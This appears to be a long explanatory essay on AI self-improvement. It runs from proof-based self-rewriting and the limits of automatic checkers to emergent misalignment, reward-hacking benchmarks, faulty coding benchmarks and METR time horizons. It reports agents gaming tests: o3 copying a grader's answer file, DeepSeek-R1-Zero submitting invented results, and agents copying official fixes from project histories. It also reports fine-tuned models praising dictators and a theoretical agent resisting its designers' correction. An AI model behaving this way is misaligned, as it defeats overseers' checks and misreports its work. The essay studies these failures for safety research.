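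Even with unlimited time, such a machine would have trouble trusting a successor that also acts on proofs. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's results, implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies this to a machine considering a change to its own source code. The machine would have to approve in advance any judgement the new version might make, but it cannot do this even for its present reasoning. One possible remedy is to restrict which parts of the code it may rewrite. Any proof the machine finds in favour of one switch does cover all the later switches it leads to, as Schmidhuber argues, but Löb's theorem is a reason to expect that such proofs will be hard to find.

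Gödel showed that any consistent system of this strength leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, because people can't do much about an unprovable improvement either. This is his weakest argument, because people often adopt changes they can't prove after trying them out. Developers of later self-modifying agents replaced proof with testing for the same reason.

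### What an automatic checker can and cannot decide

A developer might settle for less than a proof of improvement and have a checker screen each rewrite for bad behaviour, but no checker can do this perfectly for every program. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. A behavioural property depends on what a program does, not on how its text reads. One example is whether a program ever deletes a file, which can't be settled by searching its text for the word "delete".

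Kleene's recursion theorem gives a short proof that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program ever deletes a file. Suppose such a checker existed. By the theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text and runs the checker on it. The program then deletes a file if the checker passes it as safe, and otherwise stops without deleting anything. The checker is wrong in either case, so it cannot exist.

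Moser and colleagues apply this construction to self-improvement, using a proposed update that is good if the checker rejects it and bad if the checker accepts it. They prove that no automatic checker that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They also rule out checkers that use random numbers and err at most a third of the time. Hiding the checker's code makes the problematic update harder to construct, but it still exists. They acknowledge that the basic result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also prove that it is impossible in general to find just one real improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, which sounds like an easier task.

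These results are about all programs at once, and people can still verify many particular ones. Anyone can prove that a three-line program with no instruction for deleting files won't delete any. Knowing what family a program belongs to also helps. In an example from Lu, a rule checks a fixed selection of a whole number's last three binary digits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1s. There are eight such rules, and testing an unknown one on 1, 2 and 4 identifies it, which settles its output for every whole number. Tests on 3, 5 and 6 aren't enough, because two different rules can give the same outputs for all three and different outputs for 1. Three tests can be enough only because the tester already knows that the rule is one of the eight, and Lu proves that no general procedure can extract that sort of knowledge from arbitrary code.

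A checker can also reject every change it can't verify. In the Gödel machine, for example, each proposed change must come with a proof, which the checker goes through line by line. If the proof system is sound, such a checker never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many good ones. That may well be an acceptable tradeoff for a system that could do serious damage.

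Another option is to limit the question to what a program does within a fixed time, for a finite list of proposals. The checker can then just run them all. The trick with the opposite verdict no longer works, because a program that runs the whole checker inside itself exceeds the time limit. But the checker now measures something narrower than real improvement. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that shows the danger. With ten tasks, it goes as follows:

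| Update | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly to count | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another, yet the checker accepts every one. This happens without any deception by the programs. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional checks with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They also note that their theorems do not cover a checker that consults a person. The theorems therefore do not rule out a role for human review, but this is not evidence that people can decide what machines cannot.

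### When a rational agent would keep its goals

A system that can rewrite itself might also change its own goal. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would avoid this, because its present goal is more likely to be achieved if its future versions pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. Their agents are idealised decision-makers with beliefs and a utility function, not language models with scaffolds.

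In their main example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface allows it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before. The highest possible total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that playing on honestly is worth 6 by the original function, and that an agent with the new function would play so carelessly that its future is worth only 1 by the original function. The three kinds of agent value the change differently:

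| Agent | How it values a future | Playing on | Using the bug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | By its present function, overlooking that the change would alter its behaviour | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for the change in its behaviour | 6 | 1 | Plays on |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function, whatever happens along the way. It can still make harmless changes, such as faster code. They concede that such agents do well by their original function almost by definition, since they maximise it. The useful part of the result is the list of conditions. The agent has to choose perfectly, know which of its actions would change it,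 predict what its changed self would do, and judge that future by its present goal. The proof also assumes that neither the agent's utility functions nor its beliefs about the environment depend on the modifications themselves.

The result doesn't cover every way of cheating. A realistic agent might leave its utility function alone but tamper with the chess program to get the reward without winning. A proof that an agent would preserve its goals is also reassuring only if those goals are right. If the designers gave it the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it ignores the bug.

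Perfect choice turns out to be essential. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices may each fall short of the best by a small amount ε. The agent discounts the future, so a change that will ruin things much later costs almost nothing by its present reckoning and can fit within the permitted error. In the worst case, the loss by step t is

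ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the chess example. With ε = 0.01, the possible loss at the first step is 0.01 out of 10. By step 67, it has reached the full 10. An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function also loses something, but the loss doesn't grow in this way. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. They also leave out any human operators who might step in to correct it.

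### From ideal agents to trained networks

Everitt and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that systems may tend towards perfect rationality as they become more intelligent. The later result weakens this defence, because an agent very close to perfect rationality can behave quite differently from a perfectly rational one.

It is also unclear whether a trained network is an agent of this sort. The theorems about goals start from a utility function that someone has written down, but nobody knows how to read one off a network's weights, or whether the network has one. A developer therefore can't tell from the weights whether a network is hedonistic, ignorant or realistic, and it may be none of these. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* extends the Gödel machine's guarantee to another theoretical self-improving program, but only after adding axioms and a utility function from outside.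 *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that work on ideal agents also leaves open how well a system that has modified itself will handle new cases.

The theorems of Kleene and Rice apply to trained networks, since a computer runs these networks like any other program. But the theorems are about what is possible across all programs, and a developer usually wants to know what one network will do after a particular round of training. Researchers have to run experiments to find that out.

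## Experiments on trained networks: behaviour that nobody wrote

Researchers can most easily check whether people specified a network's method when the task is small enough to try every possible input. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round to 0 at 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on the correct answers to 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Their code contained the answers to those examples but no method for the network to follow.

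### How a small network learned to add

The network soon got every training example right but did badly on unseen pairs, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda then worked backwards from the weights and found that the network was using trigonometry to add.

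The network places numbers around a circle and adds them by turning, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to adding hours on a clock. It gives every possible answer c from 0 to 112 a score, which is close to

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where a and b are the numbers to add and αₖ is the strength of each wave. To get there, the network turns a and b into sines and cosines and combines them using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The answer with the highest score wins. If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. With a = 100, b = 50 and all the strengths set to 1 for simplicity, three of the 113 candidates score as follows:

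| c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

A network that used only k = 14 could barely tell 45 from 37. The other waves separate them.

Wave patterns found in a table of numbers may be there by chance, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened in the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores made the error much larger, while removing everything except those frequencies cut the error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with simple trigonometric expressions, and its accuracy did not change. This is unusually strong evidence about what happens inside a trained network, though it took a lot of manual work on a very small one.

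The network behaved exactly as its makers wanted, but they hadn't specified the method it used. The experiment also shows that a test score can give little warning of a coming change. The trigonometric method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, while the score on unseen pairs stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues could trace this afterwards, but they had no general way to predict when such a jump in the score would happen.

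The result still depended heavily on the researchers' choices. They had included a penalty on large weights, and without this or a similar constraint the network never made the jump. With enough training examples, the delay disappeared.

### Looking for the same method in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three general-purpose language models with 6 to 8 billion weights add numbers up to 99. All three represented numbers on a helix, which combines a line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Removing the helix from the model's internal state reduced performance about as much as removing the whole state at that point.

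Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models add by turning the helix, much as the small network turns its circles. But they couldn't isolate the step that does the trigonometry, and they mention a competing view that language models rely on many rules of thumb instead of one algorithm. They have good evidence for how the models represent numbers, but weaker evidence for how the models add.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the 12 months on a circle, but it answers using the same machinery as for ordinary sums. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle.

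To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to output the hidden sum, in this case 14, and never a month. This often worked even where the model had originally named the wrong month, so it had computed the right sum but failed to convert it into a month. The natural guess from earlier work with small networks was wrong for this model, even though anyone can download its weights.

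People also influence these methods without meaning to. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the way the software split numbers into tokens determined whether circular representations appeared. When each sum fitted into one token, the result depended on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. A developer who chooses a tokeniser for speed may therefore also affect how the model adds. Understanding the method can still help people predict how well a model will perform. Research reviewed in *Close enough?* (2026) found that the accuracy of the waves inside a model predicts the accuracy of its arithmetic.

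### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an unplanned change in a model's conduct that was much more harmful than an unplanned way of getting correct sums. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities.

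Betley and colleagues then asked the model about other topics, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended or would accept.

*Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a summary in Japanese, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%, according to Nadaf. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment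 persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

The most informative control used nearly the same code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the misalignment, and that what the examples implied about whoever supplied the code also mattered.

At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They used GPT-4o to help write correct and incorrect answers to the same kinds of question. Only training on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is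 also harder to catch by reading the data.

Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding its outputs instead of giving it examples to imitate. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers in a narrow subject. It too became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number and contains far less information than 6,000 written answers, so the broad pattern was probably easy to reach from the model's existing weights.

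The people in these experiments chose the bad data, and the models learned to give the bad answers in it. But the models also praised dictators, which nobody had asked for. This counts against two of the three readings of the claim that machines do only what they are programmed to do, the ones about foresight and purpose. The results don't show that the models had formed a lasting aim to harm people, because the main tests scored separate answers to questions, and a model can give malicious answers without carrying a plan from one conversation to the next.

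### Where the villain comes from

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and narrow fine-tuning makes one of the bad ones more prominent. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that strengthened after the fine-tuning. One of them, which they labelled a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers, which is better evidence that the pattern affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

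Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns back to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If they are right, the behaviour comes from human writing. But training a model on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Removing stories about villains from the training text might therefore prevent less misalignment than expected.

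Nadaf identified a set of persona directions in a 14-billion-weight model before any bad fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout the fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. The block also removed the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which would be a serious drawback if the developer wanted to keep that behaviour.

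Nadaf also repeated the security-course comparison on this model but did not reproduce the original result. The versions trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the versions with the educational framing. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measurement of how the first training step would affect the model. This doesn't refute the original result on GPT-4o, but it makes the control a less reliable general guide to what training will do.

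Emergent misalignment may also produce more than one persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same model on six datasets produced different personas depending on the subject. Nature Asia's press release for the *Nature* paper says it is still unclear how the bad behaviour spreads between tasks. Researchers can now produce emergent misalignment fairly reliably, but they still can't predict exactly how a new dataset will change a particular model.

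### Shortcuts in models people actually use

Betley and colleagues trained their models on deliberately bad examples, which a sensible company would try to avoid. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) instead tested 13 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek released in 2024 and 2025. The benchmark measures reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Each model worked as an agent on tasks such as searching logs or speeding up a program. The tasks had honest solutions but also allowed shortcuts.

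In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. Without being prompted to, an agent running OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model but submitted invented results and an empty model file, also without being prompted to.

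The rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 also had the highest success rate, 88.5%, so the best performance on these tasks did not require cheating.

The most useful comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which its developers then trained mainly to imitate examples, exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The later training therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, but it's unclear how much is due to reinforcement learning, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

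The study's smaller numbers are also a problem. Thaman reports non-zero exploit rates as low as 0.3% for a family of six-step tasks with ten versions. A single exploit in about 60 scored steps would already give a rate of 1.7%. The large gap between the DeepSeek models is much more believable than any ranking of the models near zero.

Researchers already knew that agents exploit badly protected tests, which is why Thaman could build a benchmark for this behaviour, but predicting which agent would open which file is much harder. The benchmark records what the agents did, not what their original training rewarded, so it can't establish whether a shortcut followed from a badly chosen objective or departed from a good one. Where the models displayed their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, often efficiency or lack of time. These justifications may not reflect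 what produced the behaviour, and a monitor reading the reasoning would have found none for the other 28%.

### How far developers can steer it

All of these experiments also offer some support to defenders of human control. People selected the data that made GPT-4o misaligned, and other data of the same size did not have that effect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, further training on only 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that blocking selected internal directions during fine-tuning reduced the effect about tenfold in a Qwen model.

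Developers can also change a model's environment without changing its weights. Thaman made three fairly ordinary engineering changes: moving the grader's files out of reach, checking intermediate steps and making the output rules stricter. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% on average, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

These repairs work best when somebody already knows what to repair. Inspecting a model's internal activity may help with this, since Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona pattern sometimes revealed misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did. Good behaviour on easy tasks may not carry over to difficult ones. When Thaman made the tasks harder without adding new shortcuts, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including the two that had scored zero. Those two rose to only 1.8% and 1.2%, which is too low to mean much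 individually, but the rate increased in every model.

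## Tests of how well AI systems write code

An AI system can usefully rewrite its own software only if it can write working software. Researchers mostly test this ability on other people's projects, by giving an agent a programming task and running checks on the code it produces.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose someone reports that a calendar program rejects 29 February 2000. The agent opens the file that handles dates, which contains this rule for leap years (`%` gives the remainder after division):

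`year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`

The rule wrongly excludes 2000, which divides evenly by 100. With the report and the file as its input, the model writes a replacement token by token. Its first attempt is `year % 4 == 0`. The scaffold runs the project's tests, and one fails with a message that 1900 was not a leap year. The model receives this message and tries again:

`year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

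Now every test passes and the agent stops. Unless the scaffold saves the lesson about 1900, the next job will start without it.

The same loop works when the goal is a matter of degree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model is given code that trains a small AI model and told to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

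### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Language models first learn to program by predicting the next token in code that people have written. Developers then improve the models with reinforcement learning. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program runs tests on each attempt, and the attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts to fix the leap-year bug pass. The average reward is 0.25, so a passing attempt scores 0.75 above average and a failing one 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

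Code suits reinforcement learning because tests often take only seconds and need no human judge, and the scaffold can restore the project and let the model try again. Public projects also supply many old bugs whose fixes came with tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes such checkable tasks as natural targets for reinforcement learning. It finds that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time in 2024 when developers released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

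The reward is limited by the quality of the tests. If nobody had written a test for 1900, the agent's first attempt would have earned the full reward, and training would have made the same mistake more likely. An agent that found the answer somewhere and copied it would also earn the full reward.

### SWE-bench, from 1.96% to near saturation

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses real bugs of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report or a request, that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that decide the result. Some of these tests fail before the fix, like a test for the year 2000 in the calendar program, and others already pass,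 like the test for 1900. The agent solves the task only if every test passes after its change.

Claude 2, the best model in the original 2023 study, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers considered fair after reviewing 1,699. By February 2026 the best score on this set was 80.9%, and Anthropic describes SWE-bench as saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the Verified set leaves out many unfair or impossible tasks and Claude 2 had to write its fix in one go without running anything. But these differences are too small to account for most of the rise.

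### Faulty tests and remembered answers

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six points in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

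The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of those 82 could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, which the best models had nearly reached.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from the release notes of a later version of the project. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one fix word for word when given only the task's ID. Because remembered answers raise the score and faulty tests lower it, the score no longer clearly measures skill. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety,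 lists 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after about five months. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. A lower figure is expected because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

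A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks are sound by OpenAI's two counts. At least 56 of the tasks it passed must therefore be broken. Some of these probably had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

### Agents that looked up the answer

In some SWE-bench Pro tasks, agents could also find the official fix in the software project's record of its past versions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from these records.

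In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) examined what agents had done in runs that passed. They counted a violation when the record showed that an agent had knowingly exploited a weakness in the test or misrepresented its work to get a pass. The table gives the share of passed tasks in their comparison that had at least one violation.

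| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The comparisons cover only 36 to 104 tasks each, and the agents did not all have the same access to the internet or to project histories. The judges were also language models, although they matched the human verdict in all 31 cases where two of the researchers agreed. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often these models cheat elsewhere, but good evidence that many SWE-bench Pro passes did not come from solving the problem. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had passed 12 of those by cheating, so a lower score can come from a model that takes fewer shortcuts.

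Luo and colleagues describe one repair in which their patch blocked the recorded exploit, but agents could still reach the same information another way. They therefore recommend running new agents on every repaired task. Researchers also use SWE-bench to score agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, so these flaws matter for that work too.

### Newer benchmarks

In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks by typing commands at a computer's command line. The tasks include software, machine learning, security and scientific work. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on version 2.1, according to the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. That score left little room to compare stronger models. On the harder version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench developers report scores of 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Fable 5.

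The newest independent results are from late November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* reports the company's own runs of the benchmark's 66 tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 67.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%. The gap between first and third is about two tasks, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

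Better models account for only part of the rise from 34% to 67%. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench developers removed 8 tasks, including two that the latest models always solved and two with public solutions. They also repaired 19 tasks and raised the time limit to eight hours so that agents would rarely fail for lack of time. They expect to keep revising the benchmark because complex tests, like any other software, contain bugs.

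### METR's time horizon

A score of 67% means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead expresses ability as the length of task that an agent can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates their success to the human time. The curve can be written as

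chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). Two invented agents with the same 50% horizon of 16 hours can therefore differ a lot in reliability:

| Agent | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task | 64-hour task |
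|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| k = 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The first agent has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, and the second only 1 hour. Real agents can be more like the second. The first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were about 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. The 80% figure matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, though it still allows one failure in five.

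A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

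Anthropic cites horizons of about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and says that horizons now double roughly every four months. The estimates seem fairly stable for models well within the range of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error.

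METR has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. To fit a curve, it needs tasks that an agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, and gave Claude Mythos Preview a value of "at least" 16 hours.

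Equal increases in the time a task takes humans may also not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case that progress was steady throughout, but it doesn't explain away the later growth, which was on longer tasks, where human time is a better measure of difficulty.

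METR published new tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement than on coding.

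The writer Ramez Naam thinks the horizon gives a badly misleading picture of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that he says show much shorter horizons on the companies' own tasks. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI system with a 16-hour horizon can replace two days of an employee's work. METR itself says that its times fit a newcomer to a project better than an experienced employee, and that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. But the company data measure a different kind of work, so they don't show that progress on METR's tasks is unreal. Agents also do a good deal of useful work in companies despite these limits. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

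### What a passing score leaves out

Most of these benchmarks test how well agents follow clear instructions. Auditors rightly treat a vague task as a defect, because an agent can't ask the person who wrote it what they meant. Removing vague tasks makes a benchmark fairer, but also less like real programming, where requests are often vague and part of the job is to find out what someone needs. OpenAI points out that the issues in SWE-bench Pro originally came with long discussions between the people involved.

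A project may not want a change even if it passes the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the people who maintain the projects rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, therefore grades 132 tasks on whether a maintainer would merge the change. Each grade still covers only one change at one time. Someone who maintains a program for ten years also needs each fix to leave the code easy to alter, and an eight-hour test can't measure that directly.

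Developing software also requires deciding what to build, and Anthropic says that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to these decisions because it may take months to find out whether a project was worth doing.

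Finally, tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for. Engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro for OpenAI judged that 9.4% of its tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Security flaws are especially easy to miss, since a login page can accept every correct password and still let an attacker in. If the code is an agent's own scaffold, a fault the tests miss stays in the program that makes the next change.

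## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own software

A coding agent can edit its own scaffold with the same tools it uses on other programs, but each accepted edit changes the program that will make the next one. An early experiment of this kind with language models was the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) in 2023. People supplied a short program that used a language model to improve other programs, along with a function that scored the results, and had the program improve itself. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that STOP produced several search strategies, such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version to escape a dead end.

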